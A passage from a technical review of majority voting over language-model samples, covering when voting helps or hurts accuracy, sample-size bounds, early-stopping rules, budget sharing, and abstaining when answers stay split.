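| One at 0.45 and one at 0.20 | 35% | 34% | about 13% |

Single-sample accuracy is the same in both rows, but voting raises accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second. The loss in the second row is small at first because five votes often fail to pick the most likely answer. If the 0.20 were split between two wrong answers at 0.10 each, five votes would reach 36% accuracy, slightly better than one sample, but accuracy would then fall with larger votes.

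*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that as the number of samples grows without limit, the accuracy of voting on a question goes to 1 if the right answer is the model's most likely answer and to 0 otherwise. It contrasts voting with methods that use a checker to pick the best of several samples. More varied samples help these methods because the checker needs only one right sample. But added variety can make voting less accurate by making a wrong answer more common than the right one.

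The result of a vote depends on how much the wrong answers agree with each other, as well as on how many samples are right. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider 20 stored responses to one question, eight of them correct, and a vote over nine responses drawn from these at random. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time.

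They also measured how often this matters in practice, using stored responses from 24 configurations of recent reasoning models. The right answer won nine-sample votes more often than it received over half of the votes, by a median of 5.8 percentage points across 104 combinations of model and test. The two-answer formula would miss the wins with half of the votes or fewer, because it requires the right answer to have more than half.

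### How the number of samples grows as the margin shrinks

When a model's two most likely answers are almost equally probable, it takes many samples to find out which one it gives more often. The true margin, m, is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. If each sample scores +1 for the most likely answer, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for anything else, the expected score per sample is m, and the expected total after n samples is nm. The runner-up ties or leads only if the total is zero or less.

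Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded numbers can fall this far below its expected value. Here it gives a probability of at most

exp(−nm²/2).

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove the bound in this form, and *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used the same inequality in an earlier proof that voting converges on the likeliest answer. Setting the bound to 5% gives n = 2 ln(20)/m², or about 6/m²:

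| True margin | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 600 |

Extra samples are most likely to change the answer when the vote is close, but a close vote also takes the most samples to settle. Halving the margin between the top two answers quadruples the number of samples needed to tell which one the model is more likely to give. If the model is equally likely to give either answer, no number of samples is enough.

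The bound covers only one rival answer, so Dufour and colleagues multiply it by the number of rivals to cover all of them. With three rivals and a margin of 0.3 over each, this raises the number of samples needed from 67 to 91.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and fewer samples are often enough. With two answers at 0.65 and 0.35, a margin of 0.3, 29 samples reduce the chance of the wrong leader to under 5%. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use a tighter bound that depends on the two probabilities as well as their difference. They replace m²/2 in the exponent with −ln(1 − (√a − √b)²), where a and b are the probabilities of the likeliest answer and the runner-up. For 0.65 against 0.35, their bound requires 64 samples instead of 67. For an answer at 0.35 against 13 rivals at 0.05 each, it requires only 39, even after multiplying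 the error bound by 13 to cover every rival. The margin is 0.3 in both cases, but the likeliest answer is easier to identify when its rivals each get few votes.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) made a similar estimate earlier, calculating very roughly that 64 samples can separate the top two answers only if their probabilities differ by at least about 0.25. The paper used this to explain why the gains from voting level off early, while the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

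Putting an observed margin into these formulas is risky. In a 6-3-1 vote, the observed margin is 0.3, but its standard error is about 0.28, so the true margin could easily be close to zero, or the runner-up could be the likelier answer. Methods that use the votes so far to decide when to stop need to allow for this uncertainty.

These calculations also assume independent samples, such as those from fresh requests. If the other four samples copied the first in 20% of five-sample votes, those votes would be no more accurate than a single sample. At a single-sample accuracy of 0.8, the average gain from voting would then fall from 0.142 to 0.114.

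### Finding the likeliest answer, the uncertainty and the truth

More samples can help find a model's most likely answer or measure the model's uncertainty, but these tasks can need very different numbers of samples. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and 20 others 2% of the time each, so the top answer leads each of the others by 58 percentage points. Hoeffding's bound shows that 36 samples are enough to identify the top answer with at most a 5% risk of error. Estimating that answer's share to within five percentage points takes about 370.

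When two answers each have a probability of 0.5, no amount of sampling can find a single most likely answer. But about 100 samples are enough to estimate each answer's share to within ten points and establish that the model is badly split.

Neither task shows whether an answer is correct. *CITE* (2026) develops a statistical guarantee that a particular answer is the one the model gives most often, and notes that correctness is a separate question.

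### Easy and hard questions in one test

Most studies report the average accuracy of voting over a whole test, which can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Suppose two models take a test where each question has two possible answers. The first model is right 70% of the time on every question, while the second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a single-sample accuracy of 70%, but a majority vote over five samples raises the first model to 84% and leaves the second at 70%.

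*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that checking just two samples per question against known answers helps to tell such models apart. Both samples would be right on 49% of the questions for the first model and 70% for the second. From the two rates, the study calculates limits on the accuracy of larger votes, but not the exact accuracy, because different mixtures of easy and hard questions can produce the same pair of rates.

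A mixture of easy and hard questions can also make average accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They call a question easy for voting if the right answer is the most likely, and hard if a wrong answer is more likely. More samples help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, and the two effects can happen at different speeds.

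Suppose a test has two possible answers per question. A single sample is right 85% of the time on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the test, and 40% of the time on the hard ones.

| Samples per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 66.2% |
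| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The easy questions have large margins, so voting gets nearly all of them right within a few samples. The hard questions have smaller margins, so accuracy on them falls more slowly and keeps falling after accuracy on the easy questions has stopped improving. By 25 samples, voting is less accurate overall than taking a single sample.

For tests of this kind, Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of samples:

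K = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))],

where α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the single-sample accuracies on easy and hard questions. In the example it gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five.

Average accuracy rises and then falls if the chance of a correct answer is further from one half on easy questions than on hard ones, and easy questions are common enough to outweigh the hard ones at first. In this example, easy questions must make up more than about 35% of the test. If the chance is further from one half on hard questions, accuracy can instead fall and then rise. The paper's theorem gives the wrong shares of easy questions for these patterns, but the paper's simulations agree with the conditions above.

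Chen and colleagues observed the rise and fall in accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions from the AVERITEC dataset, using up to 1,000 samples per question. The model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. It answered a hard one correctly 34% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. Li and Long's bound guarantees that a vote over 109 samples on the hard question has at most a 5% chance of being right, compared with 34% for a single sample.

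### Gains and losses on 198 science questions

To find out how many individual questions voting harms, Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The samples for each model used one fixed prompt template and a temperature of 0.7. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, but Bahuguna found that it lowered accuracy on most questions:

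| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 | Questions where voting lowered accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 50–64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 59–72% |

The percentages of harmed questions are less alarming than they sound, because they mostly reflect how often the vote was wrong. Most questions had exactly 64 samples, so only one vote over 64 was possible, and it was either right or wrong. Voting therefore counted as harmful whenever the vote was wrong and at least one of the 64 samples was right. A question with one right sample counted as much as a question with 30. For Qwen, the leading answer was wrong on 125 questions, and 112 questions counted as harmed. For Llama, the figures were 136 and 130.

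The size of the losses is more informative. If someone with the answer key had picked whichever did better on each question, one sample or a vote over 64, accuracy would have been 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. Comparing these figures with the table shows that losses on the harmed questions lowered Qwen's overall accuracy by about 9.3 points, while gains on the others raised it by about 12.0, for a net gain of 2.7. For Llama, the losses came to 9.7 points and the gains to 13.7. The average loss on a harmed question was about 16 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama.

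Voting raised accuracy on fewer questions than it lowered, but the gains could be larger than the losses. A right answer can't lose a vote if it has more than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on one question by at most about 50 points. With four options, a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest loss in the data was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

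The questions clearly varied in difficulty. On 45 of them, Qwen was right either at most 5% or at least 95% of the time, and the same was true of Llama on 37. Even so, average accuracy didn't rise and then fall as it had for Chen and colleagues. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna kept for the final test, Qwen's accuracy stayed within about half a point however many samples it used. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes a rise and fall possible, but the gains and losses can also roughly cancel.

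Bahuguna also rebuilt a method, based on the work of Chen and colleagues, that uses the first few samples to estimate the best number for each question. The method seemed to beat a simple alternative when it started with either four or eight samples. When Bahuguna repeated the analysis 20 times with different random draws, the advantage held in only eight runs with four initial samples and 14 runs with eight, and Bahuguna withdrew the claim.

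### Whether agreement can identify the harmful votes

If low agreement reliably marked the questions on which voting does harm, a user could avoid the losses. In Bahuguna's data, the leading answer was right in these percentages of questions:

| Agreement share | Qwen questions | Leader right | 95% interval | Llama questions | Leader right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to under 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 23–47% | 79 | 30.4% | 21–41% |
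| 0.50 to under 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 19–38% | 84 | 33.3% | 24–44% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 40–65% | 35 | 28.6% | 16–45% |

Qwen's leading answer was right more often in the top band, but its accuracy did not clearly differ between the two lower bands. Llama's results show no visible trend, perhaps partly because its single-sample accuracy was only just above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna treats the weak link between agreement and accuracy as an unsolved problem.

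In Qwen's middle band, the leading answer was wrong on 72% of the questions. Changing it would still often replace one wrong answer with another, because each question has three wrong options.

Bahuguna then tested an agreement gate, a rule that uses a small vote to decide whether to hold a larger one. The gate drew eight samples and returned the leading answer if at least six of them agreed. Otherwise it held a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as with a 64-sample vote every time. Bahuguna tried 22 versions, which started with four or eight samples and required 50% to 100% agreement. None was meaningfully better than plain voting.

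This result is unsurprising given how the gate works. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, and in every other case the gate uses the larger vote anyway. It can beat plain voting only on the few questions where the most common answer among the first eight samples is right but would not win the larger vote. The gate did not improve accuracy, but it used 29% to 37% fewer samples with almost no loss of accuracy, averaging 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

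The model's token probabilities didn't show which side of a split was right either. In a new set of 12,672 Qwen samples, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Across all questions, the chosen letter was at least 22,000 times as likely as the next one in 82% of the right samples and 76% of the wrong ones. Within the same question, the average difference between right and wrong samples was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +2.2.

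The model was just as certain of its chosen letter in samples that disagreed with the leading answer. On 69 questions that Bahuguna set aside for this test, the median ratio for such samples was at least 700 million to one. Bahuguna's explanation is that the written reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the letter. If so, the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows, and it can't be measured from the probability of the final letter.

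### Where extra samples go in practice

On other tests, too, extra samples could do little to correct many of the wrong votes. Li and Long drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. The winning answer was wrong on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on only 6.6% of all problems, and it never appeared on roughly another 21%. Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures by cutting solutions short.

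Li and Long also work out how to divide a fixed number of samples among questions when the answer distributions and the right answers are known. Questions where the right answer leads narrowly should get the most samples. Questions with a nearly unanimous right answer need few, and extra samples are useless where a wrong answer leads. In practice, the right answers are unknown, so a system has to estimate the margin from an initial vote and treat the leading answer as right.

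With Qwen2.5-7B on 659 GSM8K problems, the method made 42 errors using an average of 8.2 samples per problem, compared with 44 errors using nine samples on every problem. The difference could easily be due to chance. With a target of five samples per problem, the method's error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% when the samples were divided equally. The method used three samples on every problem for the initial vote, which left few to reassign.

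Giving every question more samples also adds little accuracy once the vote is fairly large. Gui and colleagues calculated the effect of going from 9 votes to 17 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They used 80 stored responses to each of 3,600 questions from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy rose by only 0.19 to 0.56 points, even though the best of these four configurations still got about a third of the questions wrong. On 14 other combinations of older models and tests, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33.

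## Deciding when to stop sampling

Another sample is worth drawing only if it, or the samples after it, could change what the user does. Suppose a user plans to draw ten samples and return the leading answer, and the first seven split 6-1. The last three can't overturn that lead, so stopping early gives the same result. If the first five split 4-1 instead, the other five could still reverse the lead but probably won't, and the user has to weigh that chance against the time and compute needed to draw them.

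When to stop also depends on what the user will do with the votes. A user who sends a question to an expert whenever the sampled answers disagree can stop at the first answer that differs from the earlier ones.

Deciding when to stop requires looking more than one sample ahead. After one sample, a second can at most produce a tie, so someone who considered only the next sample would always stop at one. *PETS* (2026), which studies how to share samples among questions, proves a general version of this for two possible answers. If the user breaks ties at random, going from an odd number of votes to the next even number never improves accuracy, so a sixth vote is useful only if a seventh may follow.

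### The Beta rule

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced the rule that later studies usually take as their baseline. Their method, Adaptive-Consistency, needs only the vote counts and works as follows:

1. Draw a sample, then count the votes for the leading answer (v₁) and the runner-up (v₂). Leave out all other answers.
2. Let q be the leader's unknown share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers. Before the votes, treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior.
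3. Update the prior with the votes. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1.
4. Calculate the probability that q is above one half, meaning that the model really does give the leader more often than the runner-up.
5. Stop if this probability is above 0.95 or the number of samples has reached a limit, such as 40. Otherwise, draw another sample.

The probability in step 4 equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. For a 4-0 vote, this is the chance that five tosses don't all come up heads, which is 31/32, or about 0.969.

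| Leader and runner-up | Probability that the leader is ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3-0 | 0.938 | Continue |
| 4-0 | 0.969 | Stop |
| 3-2 | 0.656 | Continue |
| 4-1 | 0.891 | Continue |
| 6-1 | 0.965 | Stop |
| 6-3 | 0.828 | Continue |
| 8-2 | 0.967 | Stop |
| 9-3 | 0.954 | Stop |

The rule never stops before the fourth sample. It treats a 6-3-1 vote as 6-3, so sampling continues.

With a threshold of 0.95, the error rate can still exceed 5% on some questions. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first four samples all match in 15.5% of votes, and about one in six of those matches is on the less likely answer, although the rule computes 0.969 each time. That figure is right on average only if the values of q across questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If many questions have two answers that are almost equally likely, the rule will choose the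 less likely one more often.

Leaving out the other answers also makes the rule overconfident. It gives a 6-1-1-1-1 vote the same probability as a 6-1 vote, 0.965, and stops sampling, even though any of the four rivals could be the model's most likely answer. With a uniform prior over all five answers, the probability that the leader is the most likely answer is only 0.887, so sampling should continue.

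Aggarwal and colleagues also tested this fuller calculation, which uses a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to several answers. Accuracy was similar, and each check took about 101 milliseconds, compared with 0.03 for the shortcut. Both times are tiny compared with generating a response, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the shortcut when the votes are scattered.

The Beta rule was tested on 17 datasets with three models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 10.0, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. The weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7 samples on average, with no loss of accuracy.

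### Waiting for a unanimous window

A simpler rule is to draw samples in small groups, called windows, and stop when all the answers in a window agree. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, used windows of eight samples for the MATH benchmark and five for other tasks. If no window is unanimous before the sample limit, the method takes a majority vote over all the samples. The user chooses only the window size and the limit, and can save time by requesting all the samples in a window at once.

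Li and colleagues calculate that with a window of eight, early stopping changes the result at most 0.2% of the time. This understates the risk. The calculation uses a normal approximation, but the exact chance that all eight samples in a window give an answer whose probability is just under one half is about 0.4%. The calculation also covers only one window, while a limit of 64 samples allows eight, which raises the risk for such an answer to about 3%.

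The rule is also slow when one answer has a clear but not overwhelming lead, because a single different answer stops a window from being unanimous. If two answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a window of five is unanimous about a third of the time. With a limit of 40 samples, the rule then uses about 15 on average, compared with about nine for the Beta rule.

In the experiments, stopping early saved a much smaller share of the samples when the questions were harder for the model. GPT-4 used an average of 8.0 of 40 samples on GSM8K and 42.4 of 64 on MATH. Llama-2-7B, which answered less than 8% of the MATH problems correctly, used 62.5 of 64. Stopping early never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

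These savings look large partly because the full votes were larger than necessary. Li and colleagues also compared early stopping with fixed-size votes that used the same average number of samples, which measures the rule's contribution better than the number of samples saved. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 89.07% with the fixed-size vote and 89.29% with either early stopping or all 40 samples. Drawing eight samples every time would therefore have saved 80% of the samples and lowered accuracy by 0.22 points. Across all the models and tasks, early stopping was between 0 and 1.8 points more accurate than the matching fixed-size vote.

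### Rules with a guaranteed error rate

Some stopping rules limit the chance of returning an answer other than the model's most likely one, however often the user checks the votes. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduces one such rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate.

The certificate is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each sample, bets that it will be the current leader and not the runner-up. If the model doesn't prefer the leader to the runner-up, these bets are fair at best, so the gambler's money can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is strong evidence that the model does prefer the leader. A second gambler bets on the leader against all the answers outside the top two combined, and sampling stops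 when both gamblers have reached 20 units.

This protection requires more samples. If the first sample only identifies the leading answer and every later sample matches it, then with a uniform prior on shares above one half, k matching samples turn one unit into (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) units. Six matching samples give 18.1 units and seven give 31.9, so a 5% error limit allows stopping after eight samples at the earliest, compared with four for the Beta rule.

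Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate that the certificate usually needs about 2(a + b) ln(1/ε)/(a − b)² samples, where a and b are the probabilities of the top two answers and ε is the error limit. If a is 0.65, b is 0.35 and ε is 5%, this is about 67 samples. The margin bound for a fixed number of samples gives the same figure, but the user must know the margin in advance to apply it.

On MATH-500, the certificate saved little with small budgets. These are the average numbers of samples used by Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

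| Maximum samples | 10% error limit | 40% error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 73.1 |

Raising the error limit fourfold barely reduced the amount of sampling, probably because the answers to many questions were so split that sampling could not stop early under either limit. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan then trained the model further, without an answer key, to widen the lead of its own majority answers. With a maximum of 100 samples and a 10% limit, this reduced the average number of samples from 74.9 to 67.2, and accuracy with the full vote rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. But when the majority answer is wrong, this kind of training could cause it to be certified sooner.

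Other guaranteed rules can be even more cautious. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves a rule that stops after k samples if the observed margin is at least 3√(ln(2k(k + 1)/δ)/(2k)), where δ is the error limit. With δ at 0.05 and 20 samples, the required margin is 1.48, but a margin can't exceed 1. Even a unanimous vote would need 53 samples to meet the rule. According to the paper, the rule saves no samples within the study's limit of 20.

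The Martingale Majority Certificate has a different weakness when the answers are very scattered. Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.25, the runner-up has 0.05, and thousands of other answers share the remaining 0.70. The leader is far ahead of each rival but behind all of them combined, so the second gambler tends to lose money. *CITE* reports that several of its test settings were like this, with the most likely answer at a probability of 0.20 to 0.30.

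*CITE* also identifies a gap in the argument. The theorem behind the certificate assumes that whichever answer is leading has no real advantage in any round. If the leader changes during sampling, it may have a real advantage in some rounds but not others, so it is difficult to extend the guarantee to the answer leading at the end. *CITE* avoids this by testing a target answer chosen beforehand.

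These guarantees also require independent samples. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains that correlation between samples can break the property that keeps the gambler's money from growing on average.

### Sharing a budget across questions

The rules so far treat each question separately, so the total number of samples isn't known until every question has finished. A user with a thousand questions and 10,000 samples may prefer to fix the total and let some questions use more of it than others. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) introduces Blend-ASC, a method for doing this.

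Blend-ASC keeps all the questions open and repeatedly draws one sample for the question whose leading answer seems least secure. It ranks the questions using two rules. The Beta rule works well with few samples, while PPR-1v1, which is more cautious and has a formal guarantee, works better with many. Blend-ASC starts with the Beta ranking and steadily shifts weight to the PPR-1v1 ranking as it uses up the sampling budget. It has no separate threshold to tune, but it gives no guarantee for any one question.

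Feng and colleagues found that the cautious ranking put too many samples into a few questions, presumably near ties, so they exclude any question that has received more than 16 times the average number of samples. This limit fits their theory. If the margins were known in advance, the best way to use a small budget would be to give the closest questions no samples and focus on those where more samples could settle which answer is most common. Because the margins are unknown in practice, *PETS* uses a warm-up stage to learn about the questions before dividing the budget.

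Feng and colleagues tested Blend-ASC by drawing from 100 stored responses to each question. The table shows the average samples per question that each method needed to match an ordinary vote over 64, at temperature 0.8:

| Test and model | Beta ranking | Blend-ASC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 13 | 11 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 | 6 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 14 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 7 |
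| GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.2-3B | 33 | 26 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-32B | 13 | 8 |

On average, Blend-ASC used 6.8 times fewer samples than the ordinary vote. The Beta ranking alone used 5.9 times fewer, so most of the saving came from adapting to the votes at all. At temperature 1.0, where the answers were presumably more scattered, the figures fell to 3.1 for Blend-ASC and 2.6 for the Beta ranking.

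The test included only questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct. This is a fair way to measure how quickly a method finds the most likely answer, but it excludes every question on which finding that answer makes the result worse.

### Newer signals for stopping

Some methods from 2026 stop sooner by using information beyond the vote counts. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between having the model reason in ordinary text and having it write a program, which a computer runs to get the answer. If the two answers match, the method stops sampling.

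With a maximum of 40 samples, the method needed only two on 78.6% of tasks and reduced the total number of samples by a factor of 9.3. The tests covered arithmetic, mathematics, finance and questions about tables, which all suit being solved by a program. The method would be hard to apply to a question such as which drug to give a patient.

Saparkhan and colleagues count an early stop as safe if the answer was right or the full vote would also have been wrong. In their training data, at least 99.1% of cases of agreement were safe for every model. This is a good way to judge a stopping decision, because stopping early loses no accuracy when the full vote would also have failed. But it doesn't mean that 99.1% of the answers were right, since these shared failures count as safe.

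*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for all the candidate answers after each line of reasoning, instead of recording only one vote. It therefore needs fewer responses to find the most likely answer. The method requires a fixed list of answers and access to these probabilities, and the experiments used only small open models on multiple-choice questions. Its advantage may be smaller when the reasoning has already settled the answer, as Bahuguna found for Qwen2.5-7B, because the probabilities then add little information to the vote.

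### Stopping early on wrong answers

All these rules are designed to find the answer the model is most likely to give, which can be wrong. They tend to stop early when the model makes the same error consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, the Beta rule stops after four samples in 96% of votes, just as it would for a right answer with the same probability.

Stopping early can save many samples even when many of the answers are wrong. In a simulation using the stored GPQA Diamond and AIME votes, Ding compared taking all 50 samples with stopping once the samples had reached a consensus. Stopping at consensus took 19.8 samples on average, 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong 60.3% of the time with either method. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, it took about nine samples, 82% fewer.

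Ding concludes that agreement can help decide where to use computation even when it is a weak reason to trust an answer. The simulation supports this, although its baseline of 50 samples leaves a lot of room for savings. Bahuguna's agreement gate saved only about a third, but savings from different studies are hard to compare unless their full votes use the same number of samples.

Early stopping also makes the agreement share harder to interpret. An answer with a true share of 0.8 takes all of the first four samples 41% of the time, and the Beta rule then stops with a recorded share of 1.0. More samples would probably have lowered the share. A table of accuracy by agreement built from a fixed number of samples therefore doesn't apply to votes that stopped early. The user can build a new table with the same stopping rule, or use a fixed number of samples whenever the share matters.

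### Stopping inside one reasoning trace

A related method is meant to save computation within a single response. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. At regular intervals, software runs a check, called a probe, in which it adds a short prompt such as "Final Answer:" to a copy of the unfinished reasoning and records the model's reply. If several probes in a row give the same answer, the software ends the reasoning and returns that answer.

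This resembles voting, except that the probes all share one line of reasoning, and each includes slightly more of it than the last. If that reasoning contains an early mistake, every probe can repeat it, with no independent response to outvote it.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this kind of stopping in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. They let the models finish each response and then probed the stored text, so the probes couldn't affect the reasoning. Three consecutive probes agreed at some point in 679 of 684 responses, and in half of these they agreed within the first tenth of the response. The first agreed answer was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the completed responses.

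On one problem, ten probes in a row returned 37, but the model later reached the right answer, 46. To find out why early answers were unreliable, Mo and colleagues probed the same unfinished text with two differently worded prompts. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a response and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers were apparently guesses that the model produced because the prompt required one.

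Requiring more probes to agree reduced the share of stops that returned an answer the model later abandoned, but it also removed most of the token savings. With 12 matching probes, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops (216) returned such an answer. In 155 of those 216, the rule's answer was wrong and the completed response would have been right. The reverse was true in only 16, and both answers were wrong in the other 45. With 30 matching probes, the share fell to 7.2%, but the rule saved only 8% of the tokens.

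Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three combined standards for accuracy and savings they had set in advance. A method called DEER met them. It waits for a natural break in the reasoning and stops if the model assigns a high enough probability to a trial answer. At a saving of 28%, DEER reduced accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points for the best agreement rule. Stopping early within a trace can therefore work, but agreement between probes is, on its own, a poor signal of when to stop. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest current models.

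### When the provider runs the rule

A stopping rule can also give a provider a reason to draw unnecessary samples. Suppose the provider runs the vote for its customers, charges for each response and promises to follow a published rule. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show that the provider can overcharge customers even if they can see all the answers in order and check that the rule didn't call for an earlier stop.

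Under the Beta rule, four votes for A should end the sampling. The provider secretly draws a fifth response. If it is also A, the provider discards it and reports the original four. If it is B, the provider places it before the last A, so that the list reads A, A, A, B, A. The vote is now 4-1, and the rule requires more samples. Two more votes for A would end the sampling at 6-1, and the customer would pay for seven responses instead of four. All seven came from the model, and the list follows the rule. The provider can then repeat the trick.

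The trick is most profitable when the model's answers are split, because it requires a response that differs from the last one. For a vote that should have stopped at 4-0, the formula in the study implies an average of at least 1.6 extra responses if the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum average is about 0.14. The questions that most often need more samples under a stopping rule are therefore also the easiest to overcharge for.

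An auditor could look for suspicious orderings, but Qiu and colleagues show that the provider can run the same test first and stop before it raises an alarm. In their experiments, some overcharging remained possible even with the best audit that wrongly accuses an honest provider at most 10% of the time. They don't report any company overcharging this way. Customers who request each response themselves and apply the stopping rule on their own computers avoid this problem, because the provider no longer decides when to stop.

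## What to do when the answers stay split

Suppose 20 samples split 11-9 between two answers, and the user has reached the budget or the stopping rule's limit. More samples could show which answer the model gives more often, but not which one is right. The user needs new information to choose between them, and can decline to answer without it.

The table compares five options for a question in the intermediate band, where one answer leads but has a real competitor.

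| Option | New information | Extra cost | What it should beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | None | Unanswered questions, which someone may have to handle | Abstaining equally often by another score |
| Ask for stated confidence | The model's rating of its own answer | A few tokens per response | Agreement alone, with as many samples |
| Weight the votes | A confidence score for each response | A few tokens, and sometimes access to token probabilities | A plain vote over the same samples |
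| Compute the answer another way | The output of a program, for example | Writing and running the programs | More ordinary samples |
| Use another model | Answers from different weights | The other model's responses | The other model alone |

### Abstaining

Abstaining raises accuracy on the questions a model does answer but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps using tools, in this case to search for and read documents. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. Mehta then drew sets of three runs and compared a majority vote with answering only if all three runs agreed.

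| Model | One run | Vote over three | All three agree | Coverage | Vote on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | about 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | about 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | about 70% |

The last column follows from the three before it, because the vote's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on unanimous and split questions.

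Voting raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of their questions unanswered. Most of the withheld answers would have been right, so whether to withhold them depends on how bad a mistake is compared with how valuable a right answer is. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −h and no answer scores 0, answering has a better expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above h/(1 + h). On split questions, abstaining makes sense only if h is above about 2.4 for GPT-5 or about 1.6 for Llama.

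Some of the splits may have been differences in wording. Mehta counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. With exact matching, Claude's accuracy would have been 43.6% instead of 81.5%. When answers vary this much in wording, a user who doesn't merge equivalent ones will abstain too often.

Agreement among Gemini's actions helped show whether it was right, while agreement among its answers hardly helped. On the 122 questions where Gemini used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% on the 66 questions where it used four or more. A filter based on actions would have worked much better for this model, but it would have needed ten runs per question instead of three.

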